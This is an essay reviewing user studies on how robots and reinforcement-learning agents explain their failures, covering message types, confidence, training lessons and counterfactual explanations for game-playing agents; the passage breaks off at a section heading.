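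People don't always prefer fluent explanations. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) cites a user study in which people found explanations from a large language model less understandable and less trustworthy than ones from fixed templates. The paper argues for building explanations directly from the structure of the robot's plan.

The follow-up by Das and Chernova, *Semantic-Based Explainable AI*, dealt with a different weakness. In the earlier work, someone had to label every kind of context in advance. The new software builds a scene graph, a network whose points are objects and whose lines are relations such as "underneath" or "close to". The graph also records properties, such as a vase being fragile. If a credit card is under a newspaper, the new explanation is that the newspaper is on top of the card, whereas the old one was that something hides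 it.

Most of the relations in a scene graph are true but irrelevant to the failure. For example, the card may also be on a table and near a lamp. One version of the software listed every relation that involved the object. Another compared the relations in pairs, using classifiers trained to judge which one better described the cause of the failure, and kept only the top-ranked relation or relations.

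Ninety people, 15 in each of six groups, diagnosed 16 failures without explanations and then 16 more. Some failures had several causes. Across all failures, the ranked messages improved people's diagnoses significantly more than the old context-based messages or the full lists did. Readers evidently had trouble picking the cause out of a list of true statements.

Failures with several causes were harder to explain. Only ranked messages based on a correct description of the scene, rather than the software's own description, led to a significant improvement. People in every group, including those without explanations, did better on the second set of these failures than on the first, so the second set may have been easier. The researchers also gave the software the correct name and outline of every object. A real robot would have to recognize the objects itself, and if it failed to recognize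 the card, it couldn't report what was lying on it.

### A distant robot and misplaced confidence

The operator of a robot on an offshore platform can't walk over and look, as a person in a kitchen can, and has to rely on video and messages. Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, adapted the same kinds of message to a simulated robot that inspects a gas station. When the robot's battery ran low, people given the context-based message read that it "had been working hard previously and was low on power". Those given the history without context read that it had set out, followed its path and "slowed to a stop". A control group read only the robot's goal.

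Participants watched two successful missions and five failed ones. After each video they chose what had happened from a list and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Then they read the robot's message and did both again. This design separates the effect of the message from what people could already tell from the video. Robb and colleagues analysed 238 sets of responses:

| Message | Accuracy, compared with control | Confidence, compared with control |
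|---|---|---|
| Failed action | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Failed action and history | No significant difference | Higher |
| Context | Higher | Higher |
| Context and history | Higher | Higher |

The row for the failed action with history contains the most important warning in this research. People who read that message became more confident in their diagnosis, while their average accuracy fell slightly but not significantly. "I slowed to a stop" repeats what the video had already shown, but presenting it as a sequence of events makes it sound like an explanation of why the robot failed.

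Confidence matters because it determines whether a person checks before acting. In an invented example, sending a boat with the wrong spare part costs 10,000 dollars, and a remote test that reveals the cause costs 1,000. An operator who is 60 per cent sure of the cause expects to lose 4,000 dollars by skipping the test, so she runs it. If a message makes her 95 per cent sure, she expects to lose only 500 and skips it. But if she is still right only 60 per cent of the time, her real expected loss is 4,000 dollars, which is 3,000 more than she would have spent if a useless message had left her unsure.

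Robb and colleagues compared group averages, so they did not show that the people who were wrong were the same people who became more confident. In the inspection task, which separated people given only the history from those who also read the cause, history alone did not help. This casts doubt on the benefit of history in the kitchen experiment, where one of the groups given history also read the cause.

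The message with both context and history also led to the most trust, significantly more than the control message or the message that gave only the failed action. Robb and colleagues see this as a way to rebuild trust after an error. But the robot had failed in five of seven missions, and the researchers did not measure whether people trusted it when they should.

### Warning before a step fails

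*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a robot should explain a problem before or after it fails. The 186 participants watched videos of a real Fetch robot that had to pick a screw from a bin and put it in a tray. The experimenter emptied the bin, moved it while the robot was reaching for a screw, or left the tray out of reach. Each participant saw all three failures, each with a different kind of message.

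The baseline message was "I could not complete my task." A reactive system waited until a step failed and then named that step, for example that the robot could not pick the screw because it was not able to detect one. A proactive system kept checking the assumptions behind the plan. As soon as one no longer held, the robot stated the problem and what it would therefore be unable to do. These are the shares of people who identified the cause:

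| Failure | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Moved bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Tray out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

When the bin was empty, 52 per cent of people who got the reactive message concluded that the robot could not detect screws that were in the bin, compared with 5 per cent of people who got the baseline message. There were no screws to detect, but the reactive message made this problem in the robot's surroundings look like a problem with its vision. Someone who drew that conclusion would clean the camera instead of refilling the bin.

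The word "because" probably made this worse. The reactive message is phrased as a causal explanation, but it only gives another failed action as the cause. It still made people more confident about the cause (they rated their certainty at 5.72 out of 7 over all failures, compared with 5.21 for the baseline), even though they were no more accurate when the bin had moved. Robb and colleagues found something similar with history.

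The experiment is weaker evidence about timing than its title implies, because the proactive message came earlier and also named the cause, which the reactive message did not. Participants did rate the proactive message's timing as better, and 127 of the 186 preferred that message. To find out whether an early warning helps diagnosis, researchers would have to test the same wording at both times.

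Hearing the full explanation every time a failure recurs could become tedious. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 55 people fill a shelf with a real Baxter robot over four rounds. Some heard equally detailed explanations throughout, and others heard shorter ones as the rounds went on. Whether people resolved a failure depended on its type and the explanation's level of detail, and their satisfaction depended partly on the robot's earlier explanations. But even the shortest message included an instruction such as "Hand it to me", so a person could fix the problem without knowing its cause.

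### Speech, gestures and pictures

People seem to want robots to tell them about failures in words. In *RFM-HRI* (2026), a study of a medical robot that failed while fetching items, 63.9 per cent of users preferred a spoken or written account of the problem. Their preferences did not vary significantly with the type of failure. The researchers infer that general principles such as openness matter more than strategies for particular failures. That may be right for tone, but the content must differ, since a person needs different information about a jammed drawer than about a missing syringe.

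Speech also did well in a small experiment with a real robot that moved blocks. Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld (2024), in *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task*, showed 24 people four ways of explaining a failure. According to a thesis on the experiment by Ngo (2024), the robot used its head alone or combined it with arm movements, a projected image or speech. The failures included objects that were out of reach or that the robot had not perceived. People preferred speech because it was similar to human communication, and projected images did about as well as gestures. But an explanation can seem human without helping people diagnose the failure, as with a shake of the head, which could follow any failure.

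A robot that explains a failure through several channels can contradict itself. *Effects of Incoherence in Multimodal Explanations of Robot Failures* (Pramanick, Raggioli and colleagues, 2024) combined speech, a picture of what the robot had detected and a written list of its planned steps. In one video, a Pepper robot failed to turn on a television because a book partly covered the remote control. In the contradictory version, the robot said it could not find the television, but the picture showed that it had detected one.

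The 74 participants were about equally likely to notice that something had gone wrong whether or not the channels agreed. Agreement did affect whether they considered the explanation correct and sufficient. Pramanick and colleagues attribute most of the effect on perceived correctness to outright contradictions, but the differences they report for each version are too small to add up to the overall effect, so this needs confirmation. They did not report whether contradictions led people to the wrong cause.

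A robot's message can increase people's trust without giving any information about why the robot failed. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a real robot that sometimes froze, misplaced a piece or failed to grip one. After a failure, the robot said nothing, admitted that "something might have gone wrong", or named the failure correctly and, unless it had frozen, also corrected it. When the robot had misplaced a piece or failed to grip one, people trusted it significantly more after the vague admission than after silence. They did not trust it significantly more when it named and corrected the failure than when it gave the vague admission.

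### When the robot has the cause wrong

The messages that worked best in these experiments named the true cause. Participants read that the object was hidden from view and then had to identify the cause as a hidden object, so the task was partly a reading test. Even so, between 19 and 37 per cent of people in the experiment by LeMasurier and colleagues got the cause wrong after the proactive message. Choosing a remedy is a better test of understanding, because the messages in the kitchen experiment didn't include the remedy. The benefits for this task were smaller and less certain.

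The experiments show that a correct diagnosis in plain language helps people who can understand it. They provide much less evidence about a robot that misdiagnoses itself, as the scout robot would have done. The best evidence on this comes from an unintended limitation of the older context-based messages in *Semantic-Based Explainable AI*. Those messages could name only a single spatial cause, such as an object being too far away. When the real cause was a property of the object, such as fragility, the messages could not express it and worsened people's understanding of the failure.

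No study in this group deliberately gave people a wrong cause and measured whether they rejected it when the scene showed otherwise. The contradictory speech in the television experiment came close, but the questions were about the quality of the explanation. We also don't know whether people diagnose better when a robot lists two possible causes, or admits it has no idea, than when it names one and is sometimes wrong. I expect the answer depends on the kind of fault, because people can check an external cause themselves but have to trust the robot about an internal one.

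AI models may misdiagnose why a robot failed. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a robot arm that dropped objects because its grip was too weak, the object was too heavy or the surface was too slippery. They asked six open vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to name the cause from camera frames. None did better than always guessing the most common cause, which would have been right 40 per cent of the time. The models' stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right.

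Much of the problem was missing data. A simple classifier identified the cause from the robot's force sensors 99 per cent of the time, while the best one that used images reached 55 per cent. When Pathak and Krishna gave the six models the force readings as text, the accuracy of four rose to between 46 and 54 per cent. The models were fairly small, and larger ones may do better. But a robot that turned such diagnoses into context-based messages, the form that people find most convincing, would name the wrong cause about half the time.

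The robot could ask a person instead. Pathak and Krishna work out when it should. Let p be the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right. A correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. They assume that the person names the right cause 80 per cent of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15 per cent of the time and names a wrong cause 5 per cent of the time. After an unhelpful answer, the robot acts on its own diagnosis. The expected costs are:

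acting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

asking = 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

Asking carries a lower penalty than acting if p, the probability that the robot is right, is below 0.59. A robot that is right 40 per cent of the time should ask, since the penalty is 5.4 units for asking and 7 for acting.

The person in this calculation is a script that knows the true cause, which a real non-expert may not know. If the person were right only 40 per cent of the time and wrong 45 per cent, the expected loss from asking would be 10 − 1.5p, or 9.4 units for the same robot, and the robot should act on its own poor diagnosis instead. Whether a robot should ask for help therefore depends on how well people can diagnose its failures, and a misleading message before the question would make their answers worse.

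*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that the user can correct. If the user asks why it can't grasp the greenish cup, the robot answers that it has not located a green mug. The user can object that there is one on the counter, and the software then either suggests moving the wheelchair for a better view or adds the mug to the robot's record of its surroundings.

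In tests on prepared conversations, the software correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79 per cent of failures where a condition for an action was not met. Some of its mistakes came from odd names in the robot's database, such as a kitchen cabinet listed under its product name, "ikea bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. Adding a glossary of such names raised the score to 92 per cent.

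Besch and colleagues have not yet tested the system with users, and its success will depend on how often users are right. If a user insists that the microwave is open, the software changes its record to match. That fixes the problem if the robot's perception was wrong, but if the user is mistaken, the robot will try to put a cup into a closed microwave.

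## Teaching people how a robot works before it fails

A robot that misdiagnoses its own failure will mislead anyone who believes its explanation. The alternative is to teach people in advance how the robot works, so that they can find the cause themselves. Before her robot's first failed errand, Maria would learn that it finds cups by matching camera images to the pictures in its training data, and that it can fail to find one if the kitchen is dark or the cup is unusual.

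### Making a robot fail on purpose

In *Development and Evaluation of Exploratory Experiences to Facilitate Reasoning About Robotic Systems*, Balali, Hudspeth and colleagues (2023) describe two short lessons they designed, in which people cause failures. They hope such lessons will eventually help lawyers and policymakers, who write rules for robots without knowing how robots work. People tend to assume that a robot sees as they do, so the lessons avoid describing it in human terms.

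In the lesson on object detection, a wet floor sign stands on a table among other objects, some of a similar colour. A monitor shows the camera image, with a labelled box around the sign whenever the software detects it. Participants make the box disappear in five ways. They move the camera too close or too far away, film from an odd angle, make the light too bright or too dim, cover part of the sign, or surround it with clutter. A short text explains why each change causes a failure.

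The navigation lesson uses a tabletop model of a hospital and a small 3D-printed robot. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction, and the robot compares these distances with a map to work out where it is. The lesson simulates the laser and shows the distances as a bar graph on a tablet. When the experimenter puts the robot in two similar hallways, the graphs look the same, so participants can see why a robot might mistake one hallway for the other. They also see the laser miss a glass door and a table with thin legs.

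### Predict, reason, fix

To test what people had learned, Balali and colleagues developed a three-step question that they call predict, reason, fix. One item shows pictures of stop signs and asks in which of them the software would fail to detect the sign. Suppose a participant picks a picture of a sign turned sideways. She then chooses one or more reasons from a list that includes these:

- The image is very dark or very bright.
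- The stop sign is not facing the camera.
- There are other objects around the stop sign.

Finally, she chooses the best fix, such as adjusting the lighting, moving the camera so that the sign faces it, or removing the other objects. For the sideways sign, she should choose the second reason and move the camera.

The item covers prediction, cause and remedy, but not whether she would notice a failure nobody had warned her about. It is also easier than a real diagnosis because the picture shows what is wrong.

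Balali and colleagues gave the test before and after each lesson. In the entry surveys, 38 people said they were unfamiliar with object detection and 32 with robot navigation. The navigation lesson improved people's answers. The object-detection lesson had little room to improve them because people already did well beforehand. People also did surprisingly well on navigation before the lesson, and Balali and colleagues suggest that pictures of a physical scene help people more than a general question about when a robot might get lost.

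Phone apps may already have taught people about object detection. In *Towards Improving User Expectations of Robots*, Balali, Afflerbach and colleagues (2023) asked 68 people about apps they had used to put filters on faces, unlock a phone, translate text or deposit cheques. Without any lesson, participants averaged between 0.83 and 0.88 out of 1 on questions about prediction, reasoning and fixes.

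These scores are less impressive than they look. Two of the five pictures in each set would make the app fail, and participants earned a full point for each of the other three they left unmarked. If a missed failure earned nothing, someone who expected the app to work every time would score 0.6. For the two failures, the score depended on the participant's reasons and remedy. A remedy that fit the chosen reason earned half credit even if that reason was wrong.

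Many of the same people misunderstood how the apps work. They thought that a filter app could recognize a particular person, when it only has to find a face. They also tended to reject the statement that an app doesn't "know" a face is there but looks for anything face-like. Someone with that mental model can still predict that the app will fail on a dark photo, but won't be able to explain why it puts sunglasses on an electrical socket. People also didn't reliably recognize that robots might use similar technology.

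Balali and colleagues also made web-only versions of their robot lessons that replaced the exercises with videos. Different people took each version, and the in-person lessons worked better. Scores fell in the web-only object-detection group, and the researchers think boredom or fatigue could be the reason.

They conclude that causing a failure teaches more than watching one, but the comparison doesn't isolate that difference. The in-person groups had an experimenter in the room, while the others had one on Zoom, and people may pay more attention to someone beside them. The navigation lesson was also less hands-on than it sounds, because participants found it too awkward to move the robot while holding the tablet, so the experimenter moved it for them.

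### A lesson combined with a live display

People in the stop-sign test chose causes from a list. Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020), in *Why robots should be technical*, asked them to explain failures in their own words. Their 122 participants watched videos of a person teaching a robot called Johnny the name of a cup. Johnny identifies objects by black-and-white markers, similar to QR codes, accepts only certain phrases and follows a fixed sequence of steps. The person in the videos broke one of these rules each time:

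- She turned the marker away from the camera.
- She said "It is a cup" when the robot could only process "This is a cup".
- She named the cup before showing it.

All three are instruction faults. After each one, Johnny only apologized that something had gone wrong.

One group first watched a video about how the robot works, with statements such as "Johnny is only capable of recognizing the black markers". Another group got no lesson but saw a live display of the robot's internal state during each interaction. It showed the camera image with a box around each marker, an icon for the current step, and a chat log in which a command turned green if the robot could interpret it and red if not. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither. The table gives the p-values for each group's correct explanations, compared with those of people who got neither:

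| Fault | Lesson only | Display only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker turned away | 0.016 | 0.208 | 0.002 |
| Wrong phrase | 0.891 | 0.661 | 0.035 |
| Wrong order | 0.587 | 0.253 | 0.018 |
| All three faults | 0.222 | 0.746 | 0.0002 |

People who got both the lesson and the display did significantly better on every fault. Across all three faults, they also did significantly better than people who got only one.

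The lesson and the chat log may have worked so well together because people needed both to diagnose the failure. When a person says "It is a cup", the log shows exactly those words in a red bubble. Someone who has learned that the robot accepts only a limited set of phrases can see that the microphone worked and the phrase was the problem. A person who assumes the robot understands ordinary English learns only that something is wrong with the sentence. Without the log, even someone who knew the rule couldn't tell whether the robot had misheard.

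Hindemith and colleagues conclude that the lesson alone did not help people explain failures. This holds for the three faults together, but the lesson did help with the marker, where people who knew the rule could see the mistake in the video. They also suggest that the display alone made some explanations worse, but this may be chance, since the differences from the group with neither aid were not significant.

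People who had watched the lesson were much more likely to mention the microphone when asked what hardware the robot had. But they were no better at explaining the wrong phrase unless they also saw the display, so a quiz about components would have made the lesson look more useful than it was.

Even the group with neither aid had watched a video of one successful interaction before seeing the failures. People who correctly explained the wrong phrase or the wrong order were more likely than people who explained the marker fault to say they had noticed the problem by comparing it with that first video. They were looking for what had changed between a success and a failure, as in McArthur's covariation experiment. Showing people a recording of the robot working properly may be one of the easiest ways to prepare them for its failures.

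### Five weeks with a hospital robot

A lesson can also make people feel that they understand more than they do. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants in a rehabilitation unit for mainly elderly patients. For five weeks, a wheeled robot patrolled the rooms and sent alerts to the staff's phones if it detected a person on the floor, a patient standing alone or a door that should have been open. It also sent alerts about its own problems, such as a blocked path, with instructions for fixing them. Staff could press "explain me more" to see the reason for an alert.

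The staff answered the same six multiple-choice questions before a hands-on tutorial, right after it and then weekly. Examples are what to do when the robot is obstructed and how it detects a closed door. They also rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were of each answer. Gebellí and colleagues converted both measures to a scale from 0 to 1. Nineteen people completed the questionnaires just before and just after the tutorial:

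| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Topics in the tutorial: felt understanding | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Topics in the tutorial: correct answers | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Other topics: felt understanding | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Other topics: correct answers | 0.24 | 0.30 |

On the topics the tutorial covered, people felt surer and answered more accurately afterwards. On the other topics, they felt much surer, but their answers did not improve significantly. Even on the covered topics, people got fewer than half the answers right, while guessing among the five options would get 20% right on average. That result rests on only two questions, and the paper prints both as questions about the same button in the phone app.

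A similar gap appeared during everyday use. Gebellí and colleagues compared the staff's scores with the number of hours they had been logged in to the app. The questions now fell into two groups, depending on whether a person could have learned the answer from the tutorial, from watching the robot or from an explanation they had requested. These are the correlations:

| Correlation with hours logged in | Felt understanding | Correct answers |
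|---|---|---|
| Answer was available | 0.62 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Answer was not available | 0.30 | −0.40 |

People who had used the app for longer felt they understood the robot better, but they didn't answer significantly more questions correctly. They did worse on questions whose answers they had no way to learn. Gebellí and colleagues attribute this to counterintuitive robot behaviour combined with a lack of feedback to correct people's beliefs.

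Another possible reason is that the long-term users who remained in this group were less curious about the robot from the start. Once someone had asked for an explanation relevant to a question, the researchers moved that person's answer to the other group, which left only long-term users who had never asked. Some people also completed more than one of the 67 questionnaires in this analysis, so the questionnaires provide less evidence than 67 separate people would.

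Most of the questions concerned how the robot normally works, but a wrong belief about that can lead to a wrong diagnosis. The robot assumes that a door is closed when it can't find a path into the room, so it may report a closed door when a laundry trolley is blocking an open doorway. A nurse who thinks the robot looks for door handles will suspect the camera, and she may be too confident to press the button that would have corrected her. Many staff members felt moderately sure of an answer but gave "I guess it" as their reason.

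### Teaching beforehand or explaining afterwards

The lessons by Balali and colleagues took about 40 minutes each, roughly half of it spent on surveys. That is a short time for staff who use a hospital robot every day, but a long time for a visitor who meets a delivery robot once. Staff also change, and Gebellí and colleagues had to hold another tutorial for people covering holidays halfway through their study. An error explanation takes only a few seconds to read, but someone has to build a robot that can find the cause of the error.

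A lesson is most valuable for failures that the robot can't detect. If its laser misses a glass door, the robot will treat the way as clear, and if it confuses two hallways, it may report the wrong position without indicating any uncertainty. Any explanation it gives will repeat the mistake, as with the scout robot whose camera missed gunmen. A person who has seen the two identical bar graphs can suspect the real cause. But to find out which hallway the robot is in now, or whether a motor has overheated, she still needs information from the robot or its surroundings.

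People can use information about a robot's reasoning without a lesson if they can ask for what they need. In *Towards using transparency mechanisms to build better mental models*, a study of a simulated tabletop robot, Ramaraj, Sahay and colleagues let some of their 64 participants question the robot about its internal reasoning. Across 12 failure scenarios, these participants identified the failure more accurately than those without any such help, according to a summary of the project, *Transparency Mechanisms to Improve Robot Failure Identification*. Asking questions takes some effort, and users have to know what to ask, which a lesson might teach them.

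How long a lesson lasts is much less clear. Balali and colleagues tested people at the end of the session, and Hindemith and colleagues showed the failures soon after the instruction video. In the longer hospital study, staff who had worked with the robot for at least a month answered 37 per cent of questions correctly on topics they could have learned about, compared with 30 per cent for staff in their first week, but the difference was not significant. Neither figure can be compared with the 42 per cent score after the tutorial, because the later figures include more questions. Forgetting would matter most for rare failures, where an explanation has the advantage of arriving when someone needs it.

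None of these studies compares a lesson with an error explanation that names the cause. The experiment with Johnny comes closest, but its display showed the robot's internal state and left people to work out what was wrong. To compare the two directly, researchers could give some people a lesson, some an explanation, some both and some neither, then test everyone on the same failures weeks later. The test should include failures that the robot misdiagnoses, because a lesson would help most with those and an explanation could do harm.

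## Game-playing agents with a hidden flaw

A lesson can teach people a robot's rules if a person wrote them, but nobody writes the rules for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. In a video game, the agent receives the screen image, chooses an action such as "move left" and gets a reward when it scores. At first it acts almost at random. Over millions of steps, training adjusts its neural network to make actions that lead to more points more likely. The result is a policy, which gives the probability of each action for any screen.

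Training rewards only points, so an agent can play well while ignoring something a human player would watch. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, hid the barriers in the game Space Invaders from an agent. It played no worse, because it had learned where the barriers stood. It would probably do badly if someone moved them, but until then its score would not reveal the flaw.

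### An agent that can't see its own ship

Olson and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations help non-experts recognize a flawed agent before anyone relies on it. Their agents played Space Invaders, in which the player steers a green ship along the bottom of the screen, shoots at rows of aliens and shelters from their bullets behind three barriers. The researchers needed a flaw that people couldn't spot by watching, and most of their attempts failed. An agent that couldn't see half the screen played only in the other half, and one that couldn't see the bullets spent most of the game under the barriers.

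Finally, they trained an agent with the part of the screen that contained the ship masked. It was harder to train than a normal agent and needed 160 million game steps, but it reached nearly the same average score.

The researchers told participants that the flawed agent had "a malfunction in its sensors", which is a questionable description. Unlike the scout robot, whose software still relied on its broken camera, this agent had the mask in place throughout training, so its network never learned to use the ship's position. Removing the mask afterwards would not repair the agent without retraining. The flaw is at least as much a training flaw as a sensor fault, and the experiment did not require participants to distinguish between the two.

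### How software draws a counterfactual screen

The explanations were counterfactual. Each showed a real screen, the action the agent chose there, and an altered screen on which it would supposedly choose a different action. The software produces the altered screen in five steps:

1. The agent's own network turns the real screen into 256 numbers, and computes the probability of each action from them.
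2. A second network, the encoder, compresses the same screen into 16 numbers. During training, a third network tries to work out the agent's action probabilities from these 16 numbers, and the encoder learns to prevent this. It does so by discarding whatever in the picture is linked to the agent's choice.
3. A fourth network, the generator, learns to redraw the screen from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities together.
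4. To get a different action, the software gradually changes a compressed version of the agent's 256 numbers until the new action becomes likely.
5. The generator redraws the screen from the original 16 numbers and the new action probabilities.

Step 4 has to change as little as possible, so the software looks for the point that minimizes this sum:

(distance from the original)² + log(1 − probability of the new action)

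Raising the probability of "move right" from 10 to 90 per cent lowers the second term from −0.11 to −2.30. The change is worthwhile if it adds less than about 2.2 to the squared distance.

In all of the flawed agent's pictures, the ship stayed exactly where it was while other things changed. This is the most useful feature of the pictures, and the design explains it. A normal agent's choice depends on where its ship is, so the encoder tends to discard the ship's position and the generator has to infer it from the action probabilities. When those probabilities change, the ship can move. The flawed agent's choice doesn't depend on its ship's position, so that position can stay among the 16 numbers, which step 5 doesn't change.

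A comparison group saw real frames instead. The software searched 25 million recorded game steps for one where the agent chose a different action and its 256 numbers were closest to those for the original frame. These frames looked perfect, but even the closest match could have extra aliens or come from a game that had just restarted. In the flawed agent's frames, the ship was often in a different position, which hid the flaw.

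### Finding the flawed agent

Olson and colleagues recruited 60 people who were not experts in machine learning, and showed half of them generated pictures and the other half real frames. Everyone played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. They then said which agent was malfunctioning and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. After studying explanations of 20 screens, ten from each agent, they answered again:

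| | Generated, before | Generated, after | Real frames, before | Real frames, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the flawed agent | 57% | 90% | 63% | 47% |
| Chose the normal agent | 33% | 7% | 30% | 30% |
| Couldn't tell | 10% | 3% | 7% | 23% |
| Named the flaw | 0% | 60% | 0% | 17% |

The real frames seem to have made people less sure without making them wrong more often, since the share who chose the normal agent stayed the same. Five of the 30 people in that group named the flaw. A guess at both the agent and the object would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, so about four people would have succeeded by luck if all 30 had guessed.

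The zeros in the table mean that none of the 60 people who had watched the videos answered correctly, although pure guessing should have produced seven or eight correct answers. They had evidently formed wrong theories. One participant suspected that the agent couldn't see the barriers because the barriers had more damage on the ship's side.

Olson and colleagues report their significance tests inconsistently. They say in one place that real frames significantly improved identification of the flawed agent (p = 0.0009), and in another that identification got worse, but not significantly (p = 0.1432). Only the second result fits the table. Their chi-square tests also treat the before and after answers as if they came from different people.

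When the same people answer twice, a significance test compares how many switched in each direction. With generated pictures, correct answers rose from 17 to 27, so at least 10 people switched to the right answer and at most 3 switched away from it. Even the least favourable split, 13 against 3, would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so the improvement is significant. The drop from 19 to 14 with real frames would not be significant however people had switched.

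### Help from the charts

Besides the pictures, participants got a summary of their own observations. For each of the 20 screens, they ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. The software then added up each person's ticks for each agent and displayed the totals in a table and a bar graph, just before the person had to say again which object the flawed agent couldn't see. They could answer by finding the object with the biggest gap between the two agents' totals. One participant wrote that the bar graph had influenced their decision the most.

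The charts alone can't have been enough, because people who saw real frames had them too. But the 60 per cent who named the flaw also had pictures, highlighted changes, a fixed question for every screen and a tally of their own answers. They knew that exactly one of the two agents was flawed and that it could not see one of four objects. An operator usually has no normal agent to compare with and no list of possible flaws.

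*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, adapts after-action review, a debriefing method that the US Army developed for judging soldiers' decisions. People who assess an AI without a set procedure may reach different verdicts on the same agent merely because they used different methods, so AAR/AI gives them a fixed set of questions. A facilitator first explains the rules and the agent's objective. For each decision, the facilitator then reviews what should have happened, and the assessor describes what did happen, why, and what to learn from it. At the end, the assessor draws lessons from all the decisions together.

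Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the procedure with 65 people who had played strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. The participants watched an agent lose a battle game based on StarCraft II. Everyone saw the same explanation, a diagram showing the moves the agent had considered, the situations it predicted and its estimated chances of winning. Only one group answered the review questions. That group also had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and could label the problems it found.

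The diagrams contained ten errors. In one, the agent predicted two new soldiers called immortals, although its opponent had only one building that could make them, and each building makes one per round. Unlike the mask over the ship, the errors arose naturally from the agent's training, though the researchers exaggerated some that were too subtle to notice.

| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
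| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten errors found) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision (share of reports that were right) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

People who followed the review procedure found more errors, and a larger share of their reports were right, so they weren't just reporting everything. Khanna and colleagues write that these participants were almost six times as likely to find any given error, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their recall, the share of errors they found, was about three times as high. They also spent significantly more time on the task, which may account for part of the benefit.

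Even with the review, the average person found the equivalent of only two or three errors out of ten, and more than four in five reports were wrong. The researchers deliberately didn't define what counted as a problem, and sessions lasted only two hours. But this task is closer to an operator's situation than choosing one of four objects, and people did much worse at it.

### Pictures that are usually wrong

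A counterfactual picture is meant to make the agent choose a particular different action, and a researcher can check whether it does by showing it to the agent. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) reports this check for the two Space Invaders agents. Pictures made with Olson and colleagues' method led to the intended action only 17 or 18 per cent of the time, about as often as choosing at random from the agents' six actions would. The agent received the same picture four times instead of four successive frames, which removes all movement and may have lowered the score. But pictures made with Huber and colleagues' new method passed the same check 53 to 70 per cent of the time.

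So when participants in the earlier study read that the agent would move right on the altered screen, this was probably false. The pictures still revealed the flaw because, as Huber and colleagues also explain, participants only had to notice which object never changed. But the pictures would have badly misled anyone who used them to predict when the agent would dodge a bullet.

Huber and colleagues then set a harder task. They trained three agents to play Ms. Pacman, a maze game in which the player eats pills and avoids ghosts, except when a power pill has turned the ghosts blue and edible. One agent received the game's normal rewards, which are highest for blue ghosts. Another earned points only for power pills, and the third only for staying alive. All three could see everything, so participants could not look for an object that the agent ignored. They saw five screens from each agent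 and chose up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy. These are the average scores out of 3:

| No counterfactuals | Method of Olson and colleagues | Method of Huber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.65 |

The new method was significantly better than either alternative. However, the researchers had excluded 7 of the 30 people recruited for the new method's group, some possibly because they never looked at the explanations. They excluded none of the 30 in the group without counterfactuals. Removing inattentive people from only one group would make that group's explanations look better.

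Participants then chose which agent should play for them when the goal was to score more points or to survive longer. Neither method helped them choose. Huber and colleagues point out that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. People often assume that the agent that survives longest will score the most, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts.

### Advice that doesn't explain the crash

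*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) used a different kind of counterfactual explanation. The agent drove a simulated car on a highway and sometimes crashed. After a crash, the software searched for an alternative to the agent's last five actions that would have avoided the crash in the same traffic. It favoured alternatives with few changes, and ones that would also work if the other cars behaved differently.

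Sixty people studied ten crashes with explanations. Half learned which action had been responsible and what the car could have done instead, and the other half learned only which action had been responsible. Everyone then judged new crashes without explanations, nine of which counted:

| | With an alternative action | Responsible action only |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the responsible action | 42.59% | 42.22% |
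| Chose an action that would prevent the crash | 17.03% | 18.5% |

The alternatives made no significant difference to either score. Yet people who saw them rated their explanations as significantly more useful and actionable, and felt more confident that they understood the agent.

Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that the driving task was too complex, because people had to connect a chain of actions to an outcome instead of studying one screen at a time. That may partly explain why the result differs from the one in Space Invaders, but the experiments also differ in more basic ways.

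A counterfactual screen shows what would have to look different for the agent to choose another action, so it gives people information about the agent. An alternative action, such as "change to the right lane", tells them only about the traffic. That advice is good whether the car failed to detect the vehicle ahead or had learned to give speed too much weight, so it can't help anyone tell these causes apart.

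The driving study also used a stricter comparison. Olson and colleagues compared people's answers with the ones they gave before any explanation, but everyone in the driving study learned which action was responsible. Because every group got an explanation, the study can't show whether both explanations helped or neither did.

Finally, participants could not see the drivers' explanations during the test. They had to apply what they had learned to new crashes, while participants in the Space Invaders study answered questions about the two agents they had just examined.

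### Showing what the agent expected

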